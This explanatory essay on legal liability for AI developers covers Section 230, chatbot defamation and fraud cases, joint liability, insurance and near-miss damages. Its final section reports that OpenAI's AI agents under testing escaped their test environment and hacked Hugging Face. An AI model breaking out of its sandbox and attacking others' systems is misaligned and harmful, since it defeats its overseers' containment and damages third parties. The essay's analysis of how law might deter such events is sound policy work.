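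The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue companies that were at fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed the pressure for such a law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring the directive back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member in favour of new rules as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

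### Who pays when the user has no money

Even after a court has decided who is responsible, the victim may not be paid in full. Suppose a user does $10 million of harm with a model whose filters the deployer had weakened. The court assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the user, who is insolvent, 15 per cent to the deployer and 25 per cent to the developer. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim gets $1.5 million from the deployer and $2.5 million from the developer, and loses the other $6 million.

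Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from any liable defendant, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. The victim would probably collect from the developer, which could then recover $1.5 million from the deployer but nothing from the insolvent user. The developer could recover more from the deployer if the law makes the solvent defendants split the user's share in proportion to their own.

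| Rule | User pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $0 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Joint and several liability, and the developer bears the user's share | $0 | $1.5 million | $8.5 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability, and the solvent defendants split the user's share | $0 | $3.75 million | $6.25 million | $10 million |

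A developer with a quarter of the responsibility could thus have to pay 85 per cent of the damages. That seems unfair to the developer, but if it pays less, the victim, who did nothing wrong, has to bear the difference. Splitting the user's share between the developer and the deployer is fairer to both, but works only if the deployer can pay.

The percentages are rough, because no formula turns knowledge, foreseeability and power to prevent harm into a figure like 25 per cent. Another jury might have said 10 or 40. Some courts avoid comparing a careless company with a deliberate criminal. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that businesses sued over a shooting in a shop's car park could not reduce their share by blaming the gunman. Leaving the user out of the example would also produce the split in the table's last row.

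Other places mix the rules. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for their own share of pain and suffering. Under the European directive, which favours the victim more, a criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability when a defective model injures someone, and no contract can limit what the developer owes the injured person. If every liable company is insolvent, the directive lets governments pay victims from a compensation fund, preferably one that does not depend on public money.

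## How developer liability compares with the rules for platforms and other intermediaries

In the United States, a person defamed by a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote it, but usually not Facebook. Facebook is an information intermediary, a service that carries, hosts, ranks or finds content made by others, and the law protects such services more than most businesses. An AI developer might ask for the same protection, because a chatbot responds to what a user typed and its words derive from other people's writing. Whether the developer gets that protection depends mostly on how much of the harmful content is its own.

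### Publishers, distributors and carriers

Long before the internet, judges in defamation cases based the liability of businesses that spread a false statement on how much they knew about it and how much control they had over it. A newspaper is a publisher that chooses and edits what it prints, so it is liable for a libel much as the author is. A bookshop is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory. A telephone company is a carrier and ordinarily is not liable for what callers say, because it has to serve everyone and does not listen to their calls.

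The scale follows what each business can reasonably do. An editor can strike out a sentence before publication, but a bookseller cannot read the whole stock. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law applied even to booksellers who did not know what was in the books they stocked. The court reasoned that booksellers under such a law would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too.

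In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it had not reviewed a newsletter it carried. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards for offensive posts. A company could thus increase its liability by trying to screen out offensive material, and Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 largely to remove that risk.

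An AI developer does not fit anywhere on this scale. It does not read the model's answers before users do, so it knows less about any given sentence than an editor would. But it trained the system that writes every sentence, which gives it more control than an editor has over a reporter.

### Three kinds of protection

Current rules for intermediaries differ mainly in what a company has to do in return for its protection.

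| | Near-complete immunity | Immunity if the company removes content after notice | Duties to assess and reduce risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main examples | Section 230 (US) | Copyright law (US), hosting rule (EU) | Digital Services Act (EU), for the largest services |
| What the company must do | Nothing, even after a complaint | Remove unlawful content promptly once it knows about it | Study the risks of its service every year, reduce them and pay for an audit |
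| If it does not | It keeps its immunity | The victim can sue it | A regulator can fine it up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |

Under Section 230, a court must reject a claim if three conditions hold:

- The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
- The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some content.
- The content came from "another information content provider", meaning someone else.

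In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted adverts for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the adverts, received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaints, so American websites do not have the duties that a bookshop has once it learns it is selling defamatory material. The immunity has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims.

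American copyright law requires more of websites. A website that hosts an infringing film avoids damages only if it did not know about the film, did not profit directly from infringement it could control, and removes the film promptly after a valid notice. The uploader can object, and the website can then restore the film unless the copyright owner sues. The EU's hosting rule applies the same idea to all illegal content, though governments may not order a host to monitor everything its users post.

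Hosts remove too much because they risk a lawsuit if they keep an unlawful post but lose little if they remove a lawful one. In a sample drawn from more than 100 million copyright notices, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) found that nearly 30 per cent were of questionable validity.

The Digital Services Act keeps the hosting rule and adds duties for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess how their services could spread illegal content or harm elections, public health or children. They must repeat this assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also act on what they find and give researchers access to data.

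The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest existing law to an AI developer's safety framework, but under the Act a regulator can punish a company for a poor assessment. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, a weakness the Act shares with the pollution audits in Gujarat. However, the Act limits the auditor's other business with the platform, and the European Commission can investigate for itself. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account badges, an inadequate archive of adverts and researchers' access to data, so it is poor evidence of how well the duty to assess risks works.

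Parts of the Act already apply to generative AI. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature. But the Act regulates these products as platforms or search engines and has no category for the models themselves.

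### Whether someone else provided a model's output

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers probably provides an interactive computer service, and a defamation claim treats the company as the speaker. Section 230 protection would therefore depend on whether someone else provided the content.

The developer argues that the user supplied the request, millions of writers supplied the training text, and the model only recombined them. But *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Content can have more than one provider, so a user's part in creating an answer does not prevent the developer from being a provider too.

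Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. These statements do not bind courts. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described the treatment of tools that evaluate, transform or summarise content as a new question for the courts.

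Many courts use the material-contribution test to decide who provided content. Under this test, a defendant counts as a provider if it helped to make the content unlawful. Helping to make it longer, clearer or more popular is not enough. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for shared homes. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say what they wanted in a housemate. An appeals court held that the site had helped to develop discriminatory adverts, so Section 230 did not protect it from claims over those questions. Section 230 did protect the site from claims over an open comment box, where some users chose to write discriminatory remarks.

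The judges also gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. The website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling, but if it deletes the word "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal a painting, it has created the libel itself.

A developer would have a strong defence if its chatbot copied a defamatory sentence from a web page and linked to the page, because the chatbot would have added nothing to the falsehood. Courts have protected search engines even when their excerpts mislead. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google result placed the words "indecency with a minor" next to Colin O'Kroley's name because a document listed his case directly after an unrelated one. He lost because Google had only reproduced parts of someone else's text.

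Suppose a chatbot summarized the same document and added the false claim that O'Kroley had faced trial for indecency. Nobody else had written that, and he could sue only because of the added claim. This is much like deleting the word "not", so Section 230 should not protect the developer. A summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's false accusation is a harder case, because the model generated the wording but did not introduce the falsehood.

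If a user asks a model to brighten a photograph and then posts it with a libellous caption, the edit has nothing to do with the illegality. But if the user asks it to undress a classmate in a photograph, the model makes the part of the picture that breaks the law, so the developer has contributed materially on any natural reading of the test. The developer could argue that its tool is neutral, like a paintbrush, and that the idea was entirely the user's. However, someone with a paintbrush still has to paint the picture, whereas this user only describes it.

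When somebody uses a downloaded open-weight model on a laptop, the developer runs no service, so it might not meet Section 230's requirement of providing an interactive computer service. A website that hosts the weights might have immunity because someone else provided them, but the developer cannot make that argument about its own work. Without immunity, the developer would have to rely on ordinary defences, such as that a criminal removed the safeguards and chose to misuse the model.

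### What courts have decided

Few judges have ruled directly on whether Section 230 applies to chatbots. Cases about recommendation feeds and advertising tools give the best idea of how courts might rule.

| Case | Claim | Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. TikTok* | TikTok's feed showed a ten-year-old a "Blackout Challenge" video, and she died attempting it | Section 230 did not bar claims about the feed's recommendations (2024) | The case returned to the trial court |
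| *Forrest v. Meta* | Meta's advertising tools helped scammers who impersonated a businessman | Meta's part in making the adverts was a disputed fact, so the judge would not dismiss the case (2024) | The case went ahead without a finding that Meta was liable |
| *Bouck v. Meta* | Meta's AI tools wrote parts of adverts for a share fraud | Section 230 did not bar the claims at that stage (March 2026) | The judge dismissed the case under securities law in June 2026 |
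| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | The company plausibly owed a duty of care (2025) | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement | The host had no valid defamation claim (2025) | OpenAI won |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Google's AI made false statements about a conservative activist | Google failed to end the case early (July 2026) | Google has to defend the claim |

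In *Anderson*, the appeals court reasoned that the feed TikTok's algorithm assembled for one child was TikTok's own expression. If selecting other people's videos can count as a company's own speech, a chatbot's original sentences surely can too. But Quinn Emanuel points out that other courts disagree about feeds. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court treated recommendation as an editorial function that Section 230 protects, and warned that a different rule would expose platforms to almost unlimited liability for what users post.

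*Bouck* bears more directly on developers, because the tools in that case wrote new text. Scammers used adverts on Facebook and Instagram to persuade people to buy a Chinese penny stock. According to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the plaintiffs alleged that a scammer could enter an idea, such as a promise of enormous weekly returns, and Meta's software would produce a batch of adverts with extra wording, images and video. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, but concluded that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

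On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, not that its AI had written them, and Section 230 protects a company that only helps a fraudster reach an audience. Seeborg reached opposite results on similar facts, depending on whether the company had distributed the words or produced them. Under that distinction, Section 230 does not protect a developer whose model writes every word of its answers.

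Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call it unprecedented to treat an advert as Meta's own creation because a customer made it with Meta's AI tool. They note that Judge Seeborg could have relied on the narrower ground that Meta had contributed materially to the adverts, as the judge in *Forrest* did. Seeborg was also ruling on unproven allegations, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

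The plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. Meta argued that if it had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such lawsuits under state law. Seeborg agreed. In July another judge threw out two similar lawsuits for the same reason. When a company loses immunity, the court goes on to consider the rest of the claim, which can still fail.

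The defamation cases also show this. OpenAI defeated Walters without needing Section 230. The Georgia court relied on ChatGPT's warnings and also found that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false answers showed it had not been negligent. Google, however, lost its attempt in July 2026 to escape the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court has also held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and that Google is challenging the ruling.

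In *Garcia*, Character Technologies defended itself mainly with the constitutional right to free speech. The lawsuit concerned how the company had designed its chatbot, so even a broad reading of Section 230 might not have protected the company. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will use the case to decide what a chatbot's developer owes its users.

### Helping a wrongdoer

Victims sometimes accuse a company of assisting a crime rather than of publishing something harmful. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group recruit and raise money on their services. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies without relying on Section 230. It reasoned that aiding a crime requires conscious and blameworthy participation, and that the companies had offered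 the terrorists the same service as everyone else, with algorithms that worked the same way regardless of the content's subject.

This helps developers, since offering a chatbot that a terrorist uses would not by itself amount to aiding terrorism. The comparison is weaker when the chatbot produces a plan for a particular attack. Twitter's algorithm matched existing posts with readers, but a model that answers a request for help with a bomb produces new material for the person who asked. Even then, the developer's staff would usually know nothing about the conversation, which makes it hard to show that they consciously participated in the crime.

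Seeborg was less forgiving of ignorance in *Bouck*. Meta had said that software, not people, reviewed the fraudulent adverts. He replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim "it had no idea what was going on". If other judges agree, a developer might count as knowing about a conversation that its classifier had flagged, even if nobody read the alert. A post on Goldman's blog objects that the judge dealt superficially with the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. The objection is strong, because a rule that treated every automated alert as knowledge would encourage developers to install fewer detectors.

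### Whether developers should have immunity

Supporters of immunity worry that companies afraid of liability would refuse harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer about drug interactions is worth 50 cents to the person who asks and earns the developer 1 cent. If one answer in a million does $100,000 of harm and the developer has to pay for it, the expected liability is 10 cents per answer. On average, the answer does five times as much good as harm, but the developer loses 9 cents by giving it, so it does better to refuse.

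This argument is strongest against a rule that makes developers pay for every injury. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the rare bad answer, so most of the 10 cents disappears. The rest reflects the risk that a jury will misjudge the developer's care and the cost of proving that care in court.

Those legal costs weigh most on small companies. A $500,000 defence would be a negligible expense for Anthropic but could close a start-up. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), considers early dismissal of bad cases the whole point of Section 230. On this view, a company that wins after two years of litigation has still missed out on much of the protection the law was supposed to provide.

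In August 2026 a federal appeals court held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that fails to persuade the trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230 can therefore no longer appeal that decision immediately. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford the extra litigation but smaller services will take down lawful speech to avoid it. The ruling applies in California, where most of the largest American AI developers are based, so extending Section 230 to them would now protect them less than it would have a year ago.

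The case against giving AI developers the immunity that platforms have is that the reasons for it apply less to developers. Facebook first sees a post when a user uploads it, and has to judge billions of them. A developer has months before release to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, retrain it and measure again. It cannot foresee every answer, but car makers have to test brakes even though they cannot foresee every journey.

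Prodigy took on a publisher's liability for other people's posts because it tried to remove some of them. A developer hardly faces this problem, because it is already the maker of its model's answers whether or not it filters them, and adding a filter is evidence that it took care. The exception is monitoring users' conversations, which can give a developer knowledge that victims later use against it, as in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Congress could fix that with a narrow protection for companies that monitor in good faith, similar to the separate part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they remove objectionable material.

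Full immunity would also worsen developers' conflict of interest. A developer that never had to pay for the harm its model's answers do would have one less reason to look for problems. Someone harmed by a post on a platform can at least sue the person who wrote it. But when a model invents an accusation against a stranger, the user may have asked an innocent question, which leaves the victim with nobody to sue except the developer.

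Protection could instead depend on what the developer does. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish the models' specifications and known limitations. This would be better for the public than unconditional immunity, and professionals are more likely than most people to notice a wrong answer. But publishing a model's limitations is much easier than fixing them, and patients who never see the document gain little from it.

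A sensible rule might protect developers when a model accurately quotes an identified source, for the same reasons the law protects search engines. It might then apply ordinary negligence law to what the model composes itself. Small companies would still face large legal bills, but Congress could address those, for example by limiting what plaintiffs can demand before a judge has examined the claim.

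### Why removal after notice fits a model poorly

The compromise of requiring developers to act after a complaint is harder to apply to AI models than to hosted posts. A host can remove a post by deleting a file from its servers. A model composes each answer afresh, so deleting a false answer from one user's history does not stop the model from giving the same answer, in different words, to the next person. The falsehood comes from patterns spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can reliably remove one fact from them without disturbing others.

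Developers can filter the output instead, but filters are crude. ChatGPT once falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and he threatened to sue. By late 2024 users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. This blocked the libel along with any true statement that named him or another Brian Hood.

A filter that looks for the accusation instead of the person's name would block fewer legitimate answers but miss more false ones. If people ask about someone 100,000 times a year and the model repeats the falsehood in 1 per cent of its answers, a filter that catches 95 per cent of those still lets through 50 false accusations a year. A court would have to decide whether the developer had "removed" the content, which is rarely in doubt when a platform deletes a post.

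The rule works better for particular outputs that people share. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image posted without the subject's consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The platform can remove an AI-made image as it would any other file. But this puts the burden on the platform where the image appears and does nothing about the model, which can make another one in seconds.

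Timing is a worse problem for the dangers that safety frameworks cover. People can send a notice only after someone has seen the harmful output, and by then a person who wanted instructions for a weapon already has them. Notifying the developer of an open-weight model achieves almost nothing, because the developer cannot change the copies that other people hold.

Complaints are still useful if the law treats them as reports of a defect. When the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about weaknesses in its safeguards, it wanted repairs that would stop a whole class of attack rather than the deletion of one answer. A law could require developers to investigate such reports and fix serious faults within a reasonable time. Such a law would resemble the rules on recalling dangerous cars more than the rules on removing pirated films.

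### What platforms did under immunity

Platforms have done a good deal about harmful content that they had no legal duty to remove, which suggests that immunity did not make them careless. American law requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they discover but does not require them to search for them. Many search anyway, and the national clearing house received about 20.5 million reports in 2024, mostly from online companies. Platforms also remove huge amounts of spam and violent material. Advertisers and users dislike such content, so platforms have a financial reason to act against it.

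The record is worse where the harmful material was profitable. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. Reuters also reported that Meta barred advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. That standard resembles an AI developer's capability threshold, because in both cases the company chooses how much evidence of danger it needs before taking a step that would lose it money.

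The design of social media for teenagers is the most closely studied example. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. Families, schools and states then sued over features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. They challenged the design instead of the posts because Section 230 protects companies only from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. An appeals court had accepted a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast.

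In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. It awarded $6 million in damages, half of them punitive. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies are appealing, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta argues that Section 230 should defeat the verdict because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platform, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. The argument has some force, since few people would keep scrolling without that content.

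States have won larger sums. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge there added $567 million for treatment and prevention, after finding that Meta intentionally used its features to keep users, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). In April, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence against a similar lawsuit, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

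In late August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, ending a federal trial in its second week. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the settlement equals about a month's revenue. Meta also agreed to daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on showing how many "likes" a post gets.

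Meta could have made most of these changes years earlier, because none of them needs new technology. It had voluntarily added some protections, including separate accounts for teenagers, but former employees called its safety features little more than window dressing. One of them, engineering director Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety. The settlement is decent evidence that the company did not take valuable precautions until states threatened it with very large penalties.

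The evidence has limits. A company may settle a case it expects to win if losing would be ruinous, and Meta had told the court that the four states then at trial could seek as much as $1.4 trillion. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager. The cases also don't isolate the effect of immunity, because courts had never clearly decided that Section 230 covered these features. Higher courts may still decide that it does. About 2,400 addiction lawsuits remain, and the appeals court that let them proceed in August did not decide whether Section 230 bars them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

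AI developers have less to gain from tolerating the worst misuse of their models than Meta had from tolerating compulsive use. Meta earns revenue from a teenager who cannot stop scrolling, but a developer does not profit from a customer who builds a weapon. Developers' incentives are closer to Meta's when a precaution would delay a launch or annoy paying customers with false alarms. They are closest for companion chatbots, where longer conversations can be both what the developer sells and what harms the user.

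Immunity also limits what outsiders can learn. A plaintiff can usually demand a company's internal documents only if the case survives a motion to dismiss, and Section 230 ends many cases before that point. The public first read Meta's research on teenage girls because an employee leaked it. Five years later, the head of Instagram had to answer questions under oath about the company's record.

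## Whether the threat of liability makes release judgements more reliable

Meta agreed to make Instagram safer for teenagers once it faced enormous penalties, so the prospect of paying can change what a technology company does. Economists argue that a company that pays for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and will want to know how likely that harm is. The AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill in the U.S. Senate, lists "incentivizing safety" as one benefit of applying such law to AI. If the economists' argument held in full, a wrongly reassuring safety finding would cost the developer as much as it cost the public, and the developer's conflict of interest would largely disappear.

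### When a developer releases too early

The argument assumes that the developer expects to pay for the whole of the harm. A developer that cares only about money will release a model early if its gain exceeds the added chance of harm multiplied by the damages it expects to pay. In symbols, it releases if

G > p × q × min(H, A)

where G is the gain from releasing early, p is the added chance of a disaster, q is the chance that a court then holds the developer liable, H is the harm, and A is the most the developer can pay.

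Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of after more safety work. The early release adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of harm, and the developer can pay at most $100 billion. These figures are illustrative.

| Who bears the loss | Calculation | Expected loss | Better to release early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1% × $500 billion | $5 billion | No |
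| Developer, certain to be held liable | 1% × $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Developer, with even odds of being held liable | 1% × 50% × $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

The threat of damages does not fully deter a developer that cannot pay what a court could award. Such a developer, which lawyers call judgment-proof, may release a model even when society expects to lose more than the developer gains. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

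With these figures, society would want the developer to wait once the added risk passed 0.4 per cent. The developer would wait only if the risk passed 2 per cent, or 4 per cent if it had even odds of being held liable. The gap closes for smaller disasters. If the harm were $50 billion and the developer were certain to be held liable, both would favour waiting once the risk passed 4 per cent. Liability is therefore a much better deterrent against harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as a costly hacking spree by its agents, than against the catastrophes that safety frameworks were written to prevent.

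A judgment-proof developer also has too little reason to limit the damage. A shutdown procedure that cut the harm from $500 billion to $200 billion would save society an expected $3 billion but the developer nothing, because the developer would lose its $100 billion either way.

A disaster that bankrupted the company would also end executives' careers and wipe out the founders' fortunes, which probably makes developers more careful than the formula implies. But companies sometimes arrange their affairs to avoid paying for harm they cause. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that efforts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American companies by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980, as large firms moved dangerous work into businesses with few assets. Even a rich developer may have less money for victims than its accounts suggest. Anthropic's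 cash, for example, is small next to its commitments to suppliers, who would probably compete with victims for whatever was left after a bankruptcy.

Liability gives a developer a reason to want a better estimate of the risk, but it does not improve the tests behind that estimate. Even at a company able to pay the full $500 billion, staff would have to estimate the added risk from the same ambiguous tests and under the same pressure as before. If they put it at 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the company would expect to lose only $0.5 billion and would release the model.

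### Compulsory insurance

If the law made the developer insure itself for the full $500 billion, an insurer that knew about the added risk would charge at least $5 billion more for an early release, and the developer would wait. The compulsory insurance that AI Frontiers proposes is supposed to work this way.

Something like this has worked in the oil industry. After Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of cleaning up their wells, about 5 per cent of them left the market immediately, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and water contamination fell sharply (Judson Boomhower, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, 2019). But leaking wells are common and fairly cheap to clean up, so whoever guarantees a producer's bond can look up what similar wells have cost.

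There is no established figure for the cost of an AI catastrophe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls for filling the gap in data on how often AI losses happen and how large they are, because all pricing depends on it. Waiting will not produce that data for the worst disasters. If the true risk is 1 per cent a year, there is an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without a disaster. If it is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 98 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be little help to an insurer deciding between the two estimates, although the fair premium at 1 per cent is ten times the fair premium at 0.1 per cent.

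Insurers can estimate losses from events they have never seen. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying an exercise from American terrorism insurance, in which the government requires insurers each year to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. This is a good way to estimate how much a given attack would cost and which insurers it would ruin, but it is much worse for estimating how likely the attack is, and a release decision depends on that likelihood.

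Cyber insurance is a somewhat encouraging precedent. According to Semafor, insurers suffered massive losses on it in the 2010s because they had little history to go on, then mostly adapted by raising premiums, narrowing coverage and building better models. They could adapt because they saw many breaches and survived them. Insurers could probably learn in the same way to price the risk of fraud, data loss and hacking by AI agents, but not the risk of a pandemic.

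For now, developers struggle to buy enough insurance even for lawsuits. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to get as much cover as it might need, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to EconoFact. Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies while start-ups move in to fill the gap, writes Trout, who works for one of the start-ups. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic as telling investors in November that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is plausible, since natural disasters cost the world's insurers about $140 billion in 2024 and a single $500 billion claim would be more than three times that.

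CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each American reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a pool worth roughly $16 billion. The pool gives operators a financial interest in each other's safety that AI developers lack. But the law also caps what the industry pays, which deliberately leaves operators in the same position as the developer in the example for any damage above the cap.

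Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its losses. *LawAI Research Notes I* warns that an insured AI company might run shallower evaluations, prefer controls that are easy to display, and release riskier models. Insurers usually respond by inspecting their customers and leaving them to pay the first part of any loss. Compulsory insurance would need both measures. It would also need a ban on cover from an insurer that the developer owns, because such cover would only move the developer's money from one account to another. An insurer that can refuse to cover a model until it has seen the tests would provide a useful second opinion, even if it estimated the premium badly.

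### Strict liability and the bills in Congress

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Victims would no longer have to prove that a developer was negligent, which is hard when no one agrees on what careful testing looks like. In the example, strict liability might raise the chance that the developer has to pay from 50% to nearly 100%. Its expected loss would double to $1 billion, which is still less than its $2 billion gain.

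For a judgment-proof company, strict liability can deter less than negligence liability. Suppose a precaution costs $0.6 billion and halves the 1 per cent risk. Society would save an expected $2.5 billion, so the developer should take it. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the developer's expected payment from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, a saving smaller than its cost, so the developer skips it. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the precaution has been careful and owes nothing, so it saves the whole $1 billion and takes the precaution. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell who was careful. If a developer that skipped the precaution had only a 50 per cent chance of being held liable, taking it would save an expected $0.5 billion, and the developer would again skip it.

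The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This deals well with an agent that attacks a stranger's computers when nobody intended it to, but would presumably do less about a user who deliberately builds a weapon. A separate draft by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

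Under either approach, a developer can't pay more than it has. The SAFE AI Act's other powers may matter more for catastrophes. Its sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If a company skips a required test, a regulator can penalize it before anyone gets hurt, while it still has the money to pay.

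### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way for courts to act before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer imposed on others. In the example, society expects to lose $5 billion, but a developer certain to be held liable expects to pay only $1 billion, which leaves a gap of $4 billion. If the early release also carried a 20 per cent chance of a small accident that revealed the same danger, damages of $20 billion for that accident would close the gap, and the developer could afford to pay them.

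In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had not released the prototype involved and says it never intended to, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*.

This is close to the kind of event Weil had in mind, because ordinary compensation for Hugging Face would be tiny compared with the harm such agents might do to a hospital or a power grid. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied, so near-miss damages would have to cover testing too.

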